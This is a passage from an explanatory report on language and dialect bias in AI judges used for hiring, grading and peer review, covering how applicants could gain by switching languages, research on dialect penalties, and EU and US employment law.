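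The two gains can't simply be added together. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 points to Hindi, and the chance variation specific to each language has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Always choosing Hindi over English gains 0.5 points. Seeing both scores and keeping the higher one gains 0.504 points, because the English score is higher only about 4% of the time. Seeing the scores helps much more when a person doesn't know which language the judge favors.

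There is little evidence on how strongly the chance variation correlates between languages. The closest comes from Fu and Lu (2026), who measured in *When Languages Disagree* how often at least one of several yes/no verdicts was right. This happened more often when the verdicts were in different languages than when they were repeated in one language. Extra repeats soon stopped helping, while each added language kept raising the share. The study measured correctness, not leniency, but whenever yes/no verdicts disagree, at least one is an acceptance. The result therefore suggests that an applicant also has more to gain from trying a new language than from trying again in the same one.

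But some of their other numbers are puzzling. On two of the six datasets, single verdicts were right 59% and 67% of the time, yet a majority vote across languages was right only 49% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. This would make sense if the researchers had drawn the right or wrong answer separately for each language, but then the verdicts might disagree because the answers differed. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

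### Several tries at a pass

Many institutions report only whether someone passed. A weak applicant might have a 20% chance of passing in each of four languages. If the four verdicts are independent, her chance of failing in all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. Submitting the same answer in all four languages therefore raises her chance of passing at least once from 20% to 59%.

If the verdicts always agreed, her chance would stay at 20%, because an answer that failed in one language would fail in all of them. Real judges are somewhere between full agreement and independence. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.75 between languages, her chance is about 36%. With a very consistent judge, it would barely rise above 20%.

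An applicant can get several verdicts without the employer's permission if she can run the same judge, or a similar one, at home. Resume Matcher, an open-source program that imitates employers' screening software, scores a resume against a job advertisement. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) note in *Two Tickets are Better than One* that applicants can use such tools to improve their resumes. A bilingual applicant could similarly ask a chatbot to score two versions of her cover letter, one in each language.

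### Rules that limit the choice

An employer could respond by changing how many submissions count or which language they must be in. The table compares four rules for the weak applicant and for a strong one with a 90% chance in each language. It covers the case where the judge favors no language and each applicant writes equally well in all four languages.

| Rule | Weak, independent | Weak, correlation 0.75 | Strong, independent | Strong, correlation 0.75 |
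|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four languages counts | 59% | 36% | over 99% | 97% |
| One submission, or one fixed language | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Average of four scores counts | 5% | 18% | over 99% | 92% |
| Must pass in all four languages | 0.2% | 7% | 66% | 79% |

Allowing only one submission stops applicants from keeping the best of several verdicts, if they can't get verdicts elsewhere. It doesn't stop them from exploiting a known shift, since someone who knows that the judge favors Hindi will send her one answer in Hindi. The rule also hurts strong applicants who are unlucky, because they can't try again, so employers sometimes want to allow resubmission. Counting the latest result instead of the best one then makes no difference to a pass/fail decision, because applicants stop once they pass.

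The call center could fix the language by requiring English from everyone. Both gains then disappear, but the rule hurts people who write worse in English. That may be reasonable when the job requires good English and hard to defend when it doesn't. The call center could instead assign each person a language, such as the one she went to school in. She could then no longer choose the language that scores higher, but applicants from Hindi-language schools would still get the extra half point, unlike those from English-language schools. Letting applicants name their language before they apply would do even less, since anyone who knows about the shift will name Hindi.

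The call center could also pick at random one of the languages the applicant speaks, although she could hide that she speaks English. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) study a related idea, adding randomness to the decision itself to reduce the unequal effects of gaming on different groups.

Averaging gives everyone the same mixture of shifts, as long as every answer counts in all four languages. If applicants can choose which languages to include, they will leave out the ones the judge scores harshly. Averaging also cancels some of the random variation, but only the part that differs between languages. The weak applicant's chance therefore falls to 5% with independent scores but only to 18% with correlated ones. The rule hurts people who don't write all four languages, unless the employer has the answers translated, which some institutions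 might do anyway to check a judge for consistency.

Requiring unanimity leaves the weak applicant almost no chance of passing, but it also makes the strong applicant more likely to fail. Her chance of passing four independent verdicts is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%, so about a third of deserving applicants like her would fail. If the judge also favors some languages over others, the language it judges most harshly in effect sets the standard for everyone, and an otherwise excellent applicant can fail because of that language alone.

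### When switching costs some people more

Research on strategic classification deals with decisions about people who can change what the decision-maker sees. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. A Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant may then change his input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so he changes his input only if this gets him accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury wants to judge the original input. In the paper's example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, and parents respond by buying books that nobody reads.

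They define gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage. Language shopping fits this definition wherever the institution accepts more than one language. They also warn that secrecy is not a reliable defense, because outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. Bilingual applicants could discover how language shifts the judgment by comparing their results.

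If every applicant could gain half a point by switching to Hindi with no effort, the call center could raise its cut-off from 3.5 to 4.0. But when only some applicants can switch, no single cut-off is fair to everyone. Suppose the call center wants to interview everyone whose answer deserves at least a 3.5, and half of its applicants are bilingual while the other half speak only English. A cut-off of 3.5 lets in bilingual applicants who deserve between 3.0 and 3.5. A cut-off of 4.0 keeps them out but also rejects English-only applicants who deserve between 3.5 and 4.0. Any cut-off in between makes some mistakes of both kinds.

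Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved a general version of this. When one group can game a decision more easily than another and both face the same rule, the only mistakes the best available rule makes are accepting some unqualified people from the group that can game it more easily and rejecting some qualified people from the other group. One of their examples is the SAT, the American college admission test, which students with enough money can prepare for in special courses and take several times. With languages, the advantage goes to people who speak several or have good translation software and think of using it. People who speak only a language that the judge scores harshly lose the most, while those who speak only Hindi already get the bonus.

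Raising the cut-off also burdens the people it is meant to protect. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They proved, for a broad class of costs, that an institution that gains accuracy by guarding against gaming always increases this burden, and that the increase can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. At a cut-off of 4.0, a qualified applicant whose English answer deserves a 3.7 has to find a translator, while one who already writes in Hindi has nothing extra to do.

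Paying for a translator to help the disadvantaged group can backfire. Hu and colleagues found that when a subsidy lets that group game a rule more cheaply, the institution may tighten the rule, and in some cases both groups end up worse off and only the institution benefits. A call center could cause this by offering free translation and then raising its cut-off.

Cohen and colleagues propose that employers rewrite applicants' resumes themselves. They studied applicants who use AI to improve their resumes, which costs almost nothing but works better with better models. They used 520 real resumes, half from designers and half from project managers, to simulate a job market in which a random half of the applicants could rewrite theirs with GPT-4o and the rest had no AI. Each applicant with AI sent whichever version scored higher. For a design job, the share of qualified applicants who passed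 was 27 percentage points higher in the group with GPT-4o. Under the "two-ticket" rule, the employer also rewrote every submission with GPT-4o and counted the better version. This cut the gap to 1 point and raised the overall share of qualified applicants who passed from 22% to 38%. For a project manager job, the gap fell only from 10 points to 5.

The equivalent for languages would be to translate every answer into the language the judge favors and count the higher score, so that people who speak only English also get the bonus. Resume Matcher scores resumes by how closely their words match the advertisement, so the experiment can't show how well this would work with an AI judge. The rule also gives weak applicants an extra chance. Cohen and colleagues therefore set the cut-off high enough to keep out nearly all unqualified applicants even after rewriting, but this rejects many qualified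 people too. Even with two tickets, 62% of the qualified applicants for the design job failed.

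## Language and dialect in AI hiring decisions

An applicant who wants to gain by switching has to know which language or dialect the AI judge favors. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges tend to score the same answer higher in Hindi or Hebrew than in English. In hiring, however, most of the evidence concerns dialects and styles within one language, and it mostly shows penalties for non-standard speech. A job seeker who writes in African American English or Bavarian will probably do worse than one who writes the same thing in the standard variety, so anyone who can write both usually gains by switching to the standard.

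### How models judge speakers of a dialect

Linguists developed the main method, the matched-guise experiment, around 1960 to study prejudice about speech. People listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers' traits. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version in a sentence about the kind of person who would say it and measured the probability the model assigned to different endings. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference within a pair came from the dialect.

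Hofmann and colleagues had 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, match speakers with 84 occupations. The models generally linked speakers of African American English less strongly to occupations than speakers of Standard American English. The link was weakest for jobs that require a university degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist, and strongest for jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. These findings combine tweets that were translations of each other with tweets that were not and differed in topic, because the two sets gave similar results.

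Larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so uncertainty does not explain the penalty for using the dialect, though it may explain the leniency toward Hindi. Training on human feedback made models describe African Americans more positively when asked about them directly, but it had no clear effect on how they reacted to the dialect.

Newer models still show the penalty. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 short introductions, each written in both standard English and African American English. The models judged the writer hireable about 30 percentage points less often when the introduction was in African American English, and all 19 showed a gap in the same direction. The 77-point gap for "professional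 tone" is less surprising, because many people would count standard grammar as part of a professional tone.

Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and Törnberg added the dialect features systematically, so his texts may contain more of them than a real cover letter would. The difference matters because Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more dialect features evoked stronger stereotypes. An applicant might therefore benefit from removing only some of the features, although each of the eight that Hofmann and colleagues tested, such as "ain't", had an effect by itself.

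Törnberg also changed the names in short biographies and nothing else. All 19 models rated people with names common among Black Americans as more hireable than people with names common among White Americans, by 3 percentage points on average. An employer who tests a model only by swapping names could conclude that it favors Black applicants and miss the much larger penalty for dialect.

Employers often rank candidates against each other, which may make the dialect penalty worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings grew when a model saw both tweets together, though other versions of Llama did not show this consistently. English answers also tend to beat answers in other languages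 when an AI judge compares them directly. Candidates who can choose how they write therefore have the most reason to use standard English when the employer ranks them against each other.

### German dialects and the test for noise

More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven dialects, using 350 dialect Wikipedia articles and their translations into standard German. They presented the two versions as the work of two writers and asked the model to write a short profile of each. The model then recommended one writer for a job such as psychiatrist and the other for a job such as farmworker. GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job that needs less education more than 95% of the time, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0 means no pattern and 1 means the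 dialect writer always got that job.

The models had to assign the two writers different jobs, so even a slight preference produces a score near 1 if a model applies it every time. The result is therefore better evidence of the direction of the models' bias than of how many points an applicant would lose for using a dialect.

Bui and colleagues tested whether the models were simply mistaking dialect for bad spelling. They replaced the dialect text with standard German in which they had distorted about half the words, for example by changing letters or inserting random words, and asked the models to assign adjectives such as "uneducated" to one of the two writers. The bias against dialect was stronger than the bias against the distorted text for every trait except friendliness, so the models were reacting to more than a departure from standard German. The researchers did not repeat this check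 for the job recommendations, where spelling mistakes might matter more.

Many linguists class three of the seven varieties (Low German, North Frisian and Saterland Frisian) as separate languages, but the models treated them much like the other four. So a lower-resource language can receive the same penalty as a dialect, at least when it appears alongside the country's standard language in the model's input.

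Labeling a dialect can make the bias worse. In most of the job recommendations and other decisions that Bui and colleagues tested, models showed more bias when the prompt named the writer's dialect than when it contained text in that dialect. Kondapally and colleagues also found that labels increased the bias. An employer who names an applicant's dialect in the prompt, hoping to reduce the penalty, could therefore increase it.

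### Prestige and identity

African American English differs from standard American English both in who speaks it and in how much prestige it has, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters. Abdullah and Orji (2026) separated these factors in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* by adding two varieties from Nigeria. Nigerian Standard English is the formal variety used by educated speakers and institutions, while many people look down on Nigerian Pidgin as "broken English". Both suggest a Nigerian speaker, but only Nigerian Standard English has prestige.

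The study concerns housing. The researchers gave ten models 260 statements in each variety and measured the probability each model assigned to positive and negative adjectives for the speaker as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. The table shows the change from standard American English. A value of +0.18 means the adjectives became about 20% more probable.

| Role | Adjectives | African American English | Nigerian Standard English | Nigerian Pidgin |
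|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Negative | +0.03 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Tenant | Positive | −0.22 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Neighbor | Negative | +0.22 | −0.24 | +0.09 |
| Neighbor | Positive | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Roommate | Negative | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.11 |
| Roommate | Positive | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

Nigerian Standard English drew fewer negative adjectives than standard American English in all three roles, so sounding Nigerian did not by itself lead to a penalty. Abdullah and Orji say that models penalize the dialect in neighbors, but they get this result by averaging positive and negative adjectives together, which counts a drop in words such as "shady" against the speaker when it should count in her favor.

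The evidence of a penalty for Pidgin is mixed, because positive adjectives also became more probable. For roommates, both "loud" and "quiet" became more probable. The increase was slightly larger for negative adjectives in each role, and some of them increased a lot. "Foreign" became more than twice as probable for neighbors, and "corrupt" and "lazy" became about two thirds more probable for tenants.

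All the average effects are small, only modestly larger than those of changing a statement from liking red to liking blue. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and may have made casual tweets more formal when putting them into Nigerian Standard English. Formality alone can affect a model's decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that one model approved the same loan applications slightly more often in formal than in casual language.

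If the pattern holds in hiring, a Nigerian applicant would gain by switching from Pidgin to Nigerian Standard English and would not need to imitate an American.

### Interviews and résumés

Experiments with interviews and résumés are closer to real hiring, but they tend not to separate the effect of language from other differences between people or texts. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared English-language interview transcripts from 99 job seekers in India and 95 recruited in the UK and Ireland. The researchers removed names and places, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score the transcripts from 1 to 5. The Indian transcripts scored lower, and a gap of 0.44 points in hireability remained after the researchers adjusted for features such as vocabulary, sentence length and hedging.

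Language may not be the cause of the gap between the two groups. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group was 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. The software that transcribed the interviews may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. To learn how much of the gap was deserved, researchers would need to have recruiters rate the same answers or to compare two groups with similar experience.

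*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compared emails by native speakers and learners. Six models, given no information about the writers, rated the learners' emails lower, especially for fluency. Native Japanese readers did the same, so some of the difference may reflect real problems in the writing. Whatever the cause, an applicant who switches to a language she is still learning risks lower ratings.

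In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of hedging by preparing two versions of answers to 100 interview questions. The versions had the same content, but one was confident and the other included hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps". Seven models gave the confident answers an average of 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged answers 2.61, which is 20% lower. The study's abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly how much higher the confident answers scored.

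That gap of 0.67 points is larger than the half-point gap between Hindi and English, although the tasks were different. Both versions were in English, but the result matters for comparisons between languages because polite speech involves more hedging in some languages than in others. If a translator keeps every polite "perhaps", the applicant may lose points for style, which would look like a penalty for her language.

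Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, changed the presentation of résumés but kept the qualifications the same. They created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one in five ways:

- bullet points
- a wordier version
- paragraphs
- prose polished by AI
- text with the layout errors that arise when software extracts it from a file

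Six small open models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers then compared the candidates in pairs. A different presentation changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these changes are minor, because the measure counts ties that became narrow leads and includes pairs of equally qualified candidates.

Chen and Xiao did not change the language either. A translated résumé usually also differs from the original in length and polish, and those differences could change its score.

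Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes a trial of two commercial AI recruitment platforms in which identical CVs got different scores on different attempts. An applicant who submits one English and one Spanish version to such a platform cannot tell from the two scores which language it favors.

### One résumé in several languages

No published study seems to have put the same résumé through an AI screener in several languages and compared the scores. But recruitment companies have known for years that résumés and job descriptions may be in different languages. The staffing company Randstad reported in *conSultantBERT* (2021) that about 10% of résumés in the Netherlands were in English, while many job descriptions were in Dutch. It built software to match people with jobs whatever language they wrote in.

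*Mitigating Language Bias in Cross-Lingual Job Retrieval* (2025) tested job searches in Thai and English and found that a widely used multilingual model favored results in the language of the search. But the top systems in a competition described by Gasco et al. (2026) in *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* lost little accuracy when matching across English and Spanish. Both studies measured whether software finds the right matches, not whether an applicant's score would change if she applied in a different language.

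Other experiments vary the languages applicants claim to speak. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) changed only the "Languages" line on résumés for 98 jobs that did not ask for a particular language, and the outcomes still depended on which language was listed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes a model that rejected a résumé for an IT job, then approved it when fluent Spanish and experience translating documents were added. A résumé written in Spanish also shows that the applicant knows Spanish, so a fair test has to separate credit for this skill from the effect of the language the résumé is written in.

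A test of whether language affects AI hiring decisions could use the 105 fictional résumés and matching job descriptions that *JobResQA* (Carrino, Estrella and colleagues, 2026) published in English, Spanish, Italian, German and Chinese. The paper used them to measure how accurately models answer questions about a résumé. The large version of Llama 3.3 scored 0.73 in English but 0.47 in German, while the large version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.64 in German but 0.43 in Italian. These erratic drops may have causes other than poor reading, such as answers in the wrong language, which the scoring penalized. An AI judge assigned the scores, and it may itself treat the five languages differently.

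Researchers could use these texts to run the missing test. They would list the same language skills in every version, so that a Spanish résumé gets no extra credit for its author's Spanish. They would pair each résumé with an unsuitable job as well as a suitable one, because judges may be lenient only toward weak applications. They would also vary the language of the job description independently of the résumé's, which gives 25 combinations for each résumé and job. This would show whether a screener favors one language or just favors résumés in the same language as the job description.

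The researchers would need to score each version several times to measure random variation. They would also need to score reworded versions in each language to see how much of any gap could come from the translator's style. Bilingual recruiters would rate a sample of the résumés to check whether the versions deserve equal scores.

### Employment law in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates count as high-risk. The rules for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027. From then on, developers must check a system's training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. They must also tell employers how accurate the system is. Employers must have someone oversee the system and must tell applicants that they use it.

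The Act sets no limit on how much scores may differ between languages. A developer who finds a half-point gap therefore has to ask whether it leads to discrimination that other EU laws prohibit. The EU's employment directives do not list language as a protected characteristic, but EU law prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin and, among EU citizens, by nationality, including indirectly through a rule that looks neutral.

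Lavi (2021), in *Learning to Match Job Candidates Using Multilingual Bi-Encoder BERT*, notes that the language of a résumé correlates with nationality, so software that favors one language may discriminate by nationality. An employer may require a language that the job needs. But if the job does not require Dutch and the employer accepts résumés in both Polish and Dutch, it would be much harder to justify scoring a Polish résumé lower than a Dutch one with the same content.

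Applicants have some protection before December 2027. Discrimination law applies to decisions made with software, and EU data protection law restricts important decisions that are fully automated.

### Employment law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by national origin or race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it, has long considered unequal treatment based on a national group's linguistic characteristics to be national-origin discrimination. A penalty for using African American English would fit better under racial discrimination.

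Employers can also break this law unintentionally if a practice disproportionately screens out one group and they cannot show that the job requires it. An employer could defend an English test for a job that involves speaking English, but it could hardly defend a screener that scores the same content differently in English and Spanish, because the difference does not reflect the applicant's ability.

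The law compares groups of people rather than languages, which can hide a gap between languages. Under a traditional rule of thumb, regulators suspect discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. Suppose a screener passes 60% of English applications and 40% of equally good Spanish ones. If half of the applicants of Mexican origin write in Spanish and everyone else writes in English, 50% of the Mexican-origin applicants pass, compared with 60% of the others. The ratio between the groups is 0.83, which satisfies the rule, although the ratio between the languages is only 0.67. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, so they could miss the gap too.

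The ability to switch may also weaken an applicant's case. In *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a company's rule requiring employees to speak only English at work did not significantly harm bilingual employees, because they could easily comply. An employer might similarly argue that a bilingual applicant who lost points by applying in Spanish could have applied in English, though that argument would not work against someone who speaks only Spanish.

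If the AI judge favors Hindi, Americans who speak only English may have a complaint. Title VII protects them too, and the EEOC announced in 2025 that it would act against employers who prefer foreign workers to Americans. But if the bias is unintentional, they might have to sue without the agency's help, because the president ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority.

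## Language and dialect in AI grading and peer review

A grader should judge a student's language only when the exam tests it, much as an employer may require good English for a job that involves English. In a physics exam, a student who correctly explains why a heavy ball and a light one fall at the same speed deserves the same mark in Hindi, English or a mixture of the two, provided the school allows it. A test of written English measures grammar and vocabulary, so a grader should take off points for mistakes in them.

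Grading and peer review often assess both content and language. A history teacher may award most of the points for the argument and a few for clear writing. Journal editors want readable English, although reviewers should mainly judge the research. A lower score for clumsy English is a bias only if the penalty is larger than the teacher or editors intended.

### Accuracy and leniency

Most studies of AI grading in several languages report how often the grader is right, but a student who can choose her language also needs to know whether its mistakes tend to raise or lower grades. The table compares a grader of English answers with three possible graders of answers in Telugu, a language of southern India. The numbers are made up, and half of the answers are correct.

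| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Telugu, lenient | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Telugu, harsh | 65% | 5% | 80% |
| Telugu, erratic | 80% | 20% | 80% |

All three Telugu graders are equally accurate. With the lenient one, a student can only gain by switching to Telugu, and with the harsh one she can only lose. With the erratic one, switching helps if her answer is probably wrong and hurts if it is probably right. She can plan a switch that helps her only if she knows which kind of grader she faces, and she can't learn that from the graders' accuracy.

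*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. The models had to identify the misconception behind a wrong math answer, choose the right feedback for it, tutor a simulated student and grade translations. On the first three tasks, the models averaged 70.9% in English, 63% to 68% in Hindi, Farsi, Arabic and Ukrainian, 55.3% in Czech and 49.7% in Telugu.

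Strong models showed much smaller gaps on clear-cut tasks. GPT-4o identified the misconception 97.6% of the time in English and at least 94% in every other language tested. For some models, the language of the instructions mattered more than the language of the student's work. Mistral Large identified 89.7% of the misconceptions in Telugu student work when the instructions were in English, but 35.5% when the instructions were also in Telugu.

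Only the translation task involved giving a grade. The researchers took machine translations of simple English sentences, made a copy of each with one word replaced at random, and had the models grade both from 1 to 5. A model succeeded if it gave the altered copy a lower grade, which would happen 40% of the time with random grades. With instructions in English, the models succeeded at least 97% of the time in Czech but only 25% to 81% in Telugu.

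Command A, the model at 25%, did worse than random grading, presumably because it often gave both versions the same grade. It was lenient toward bad translations if that grade was a 5 and harsh on good ones if it was a 2. Some of the low grades may have been fair, though, because some of the undamaged sentences may already have been poor. The Telugu translations scored well below those in the other five languages on an automatic quality check.

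AI graders may be even less accurate for students who mix languages. For *Improving Bilingual Capabilities of Language Models to Support Diverse Linguistic Practices* (2024), Syamkumar, Tseng and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 short answers to school science and social science questions, some acceptable and some not. They told it to make the wrong answers plausible and about as long as the right ones, because without careful prompting they were short and unrealistic. The model then translated the answers into Spanish and into a mixture of Spanish and English, and two small models marked every version as acceptable or unacceptable.

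They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a grader ranks a random acceptable answer above a random unacceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama 3.1 scored 0.90 in English, 0.83 in Spanish and 0.74 on mixed answers, and Mistral NeMo scored 0.84, 0.73 and 0.69. Further training on just 150 graded mixed answers raised their scores on mixed answers to 0.94 and 0.95. Current models may not have this problem. AUC has the same limitation as accuracy, because the three imaginary Telugu graders would each get 0.80.

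In an early study, *Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers*, Schneider, Schenk and Niklaus (2023) had ChatGPT grade answers from a data science exam in English and an information systems exam in German. ChatGPT occasionally marked German answers down for grammar and spelling, but never English ones. It also graded students who wrote poor English more leniently than the teacher did. The exams had different questions and students, so the German answers may have contained more mistakes.

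The clearest evidence on whether switching languages raises or lowers a grade comes from the exam questions that Liu and colleagues used. Switching to a low-resource language made Jev more lenient toward wrong answers and Qwen3.8-27B harsher on right ones. A student with a wrong answer would therefore gain from switching if graded by Jev, but not by Qwen3.8-27B.

### Informal and non-native phrasing

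Even within one language, a student can often choose between a formal and a casual style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote every answer three ways: with grammar and spelling errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal math answer included the line "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 graded all versions from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or non-standard English.

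Both models gave the rewritten essays lower scores anyway. The table shows the average number of points lost and Cohen's d, a standardized measure of the size of a difference.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Cohen's d | Qwen 2.5 | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

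A d of 0.8 is usually considered large, but the figures in this study fit a version of d that divides the average loss by the standard deviation of the loss across essays. On that reading, a d of 4.25 means that Llama took nearly the same amount off every informal essay, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. A student who writes informally can therefore expect a similar penalty each time.

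In mathematics and programming, the losses were mostly close to zero. The only statistically significant loss was Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing in math, and one such result among 12 comparisons could easily be chance. Both models gave most math answers nearly full marks, which left little room for differences. A grader can also check whether *x* equals 4 however the answer is worded, while the quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording.

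Rewriting the essays may have lowered their quality. Jadhav and colleagues set one human score per question and did not have people grade the rewritten versions, so nobody checked whether a slangy essay still argued as well as the original. A teacher might reasonably have scored it one point lower. But misspelled words alone do not weaken an argument, and both models also took points off for grammar and spelling.

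### Essays by writers with different first languages

Everyone who takes a test of English as a foreign language writes in English, but traces of their first language remain. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test that many universities require of foreign applicants, with 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. A version of Gemma 3 trained on 480 other graded essays scored them from 0 to 5.

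The public data show only whether human raters placed an essay in the low, medium or high band, so Gayed compared the model's scores within each band. Essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones. German speakers scored highest relative to the average for their band, at +0.55 standard deviations, followed by French speakers at +0.32 and Hindi speakers at +0.29. Japanese and Korean speakers scored lowest, at −0.34. Turkish and Italian speakers were almost exactly average.

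These differences put many essays in a different band from the one human raters had chosen. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model also placed 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the low band, the model moved up 52% of those by the European group and 34% of those by the East Asian group.

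Whether this is bias depends on how the two groups' essays differed in quality within each band. The high band covers human scores from 4.0 to 5.0. If the German speakers' essays in that band deserved 4.5 on average and the Japanese speakers' deserved 4.2, a gap of 0.3 points would be correct. That is plausible, because 61% of all the German speakers' essays were in the high band and only 17% of the Japanese speakers' were, so the German speakers probably also did better within it. The original human scores would settle the question, but they are not public.

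Gayed ruled out unequal numbers of training essays as an explanation. The training set included 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored Korean speakers below average and Spanish speakers above average. An earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), which Gayed summarizes, found that a version of GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers more than French, Spanish or Chinese speakers, so the pattern is probably not limited to one model.

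Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked whether a model can recognize non-native writers and whether this affects their scores. They gave GPT-4o about 5,600 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Averaged over six topics, it correctly classified the writer as a native or non-native speaker 82% of the time. Answering "native" every time would have been more accurate, because about 90% of the students were native speakers. GPT-4o beat that baseline on only one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and it was right 86% of the time.

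In separate sessions, GPT-4o scored the essays from 1 to 6. Among writers whose background it had identified correctly, its scores for non-native speakers were on average 0.21 points further from the human scores than its scores for native speakers. For the other writers, its scores for native speakers were further off, but by only 0.04 points. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the non-native speakers' scores were too high or too low.

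The non-native writers whom GPT-4o recognizes are presumably those whose English is most unusual. That alone may make their essays harder to score, so recognition may not cause the larger errors. The student's gender made almost no difference to the scores. A 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found no significant first-language bias in GPT-4's scoring.

Test takers cannot change their first language. They could try to remove its traces from their English, but Gayed did not examine which features of the essays the model responded to, so they would not know which ones to change.

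### The same abstract in Chinese and English

Scholars often have a choice of language, and Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether that choice affects AI evaluations in *Does language bias GenAI academic evaluation in humanities and social sciences?* They used 1,150 Chinese papers from 23 disciplines whose authors had published the title and abstract in both Chinese and English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored each version five times for qualities such as originality and rigor.

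GPT-4o scored the English versions of the abstracts higher (d = 1.10), and DeepSeek-V3 scored the Chinese versions higher (d = 0.87). Each preference appeared in all 23 disciplines. The two models scored the same texts, so translation quality cannot explain both results, though the English abstracts may have been clumsier than the Chinese ones.

The instructions were in the same language as the abstract, so they may account for part of the effect. Averaging five scores removes much of the random variation, which makes d larger than it would be for a single review. The papers came from a database that accepts only about 0.5% of candidates, so the study cannot show how the models score weak papers. This limits the comparison with Zhou and colleagues, who found that AI judges scored weak answers more generously in Chinese than in English.

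Both models made more critical comments about the English versions, but GPT-4o gave those versions higher scores. An author who used GPT-4o's comments to infer which language it favored would therefore pick the wrong one.

### Native phrasing and confidence in research papers

Most international conferences accept papers only in English, so researchers submitting to them can vary only the kind of English they use. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. One pair of versions imitated native and non-native academic writing. Another pair differed in confidence, with one version full of hedges such as "may" and "suggests". Six AI reviewers then rated each version from 1 to 10. The table shows how often one version of a paper scored higher than its counterpart. The remaining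 pairs were ties.

| AI reviewer | Native higher | Non-native higher | Confident higher | Hedged higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
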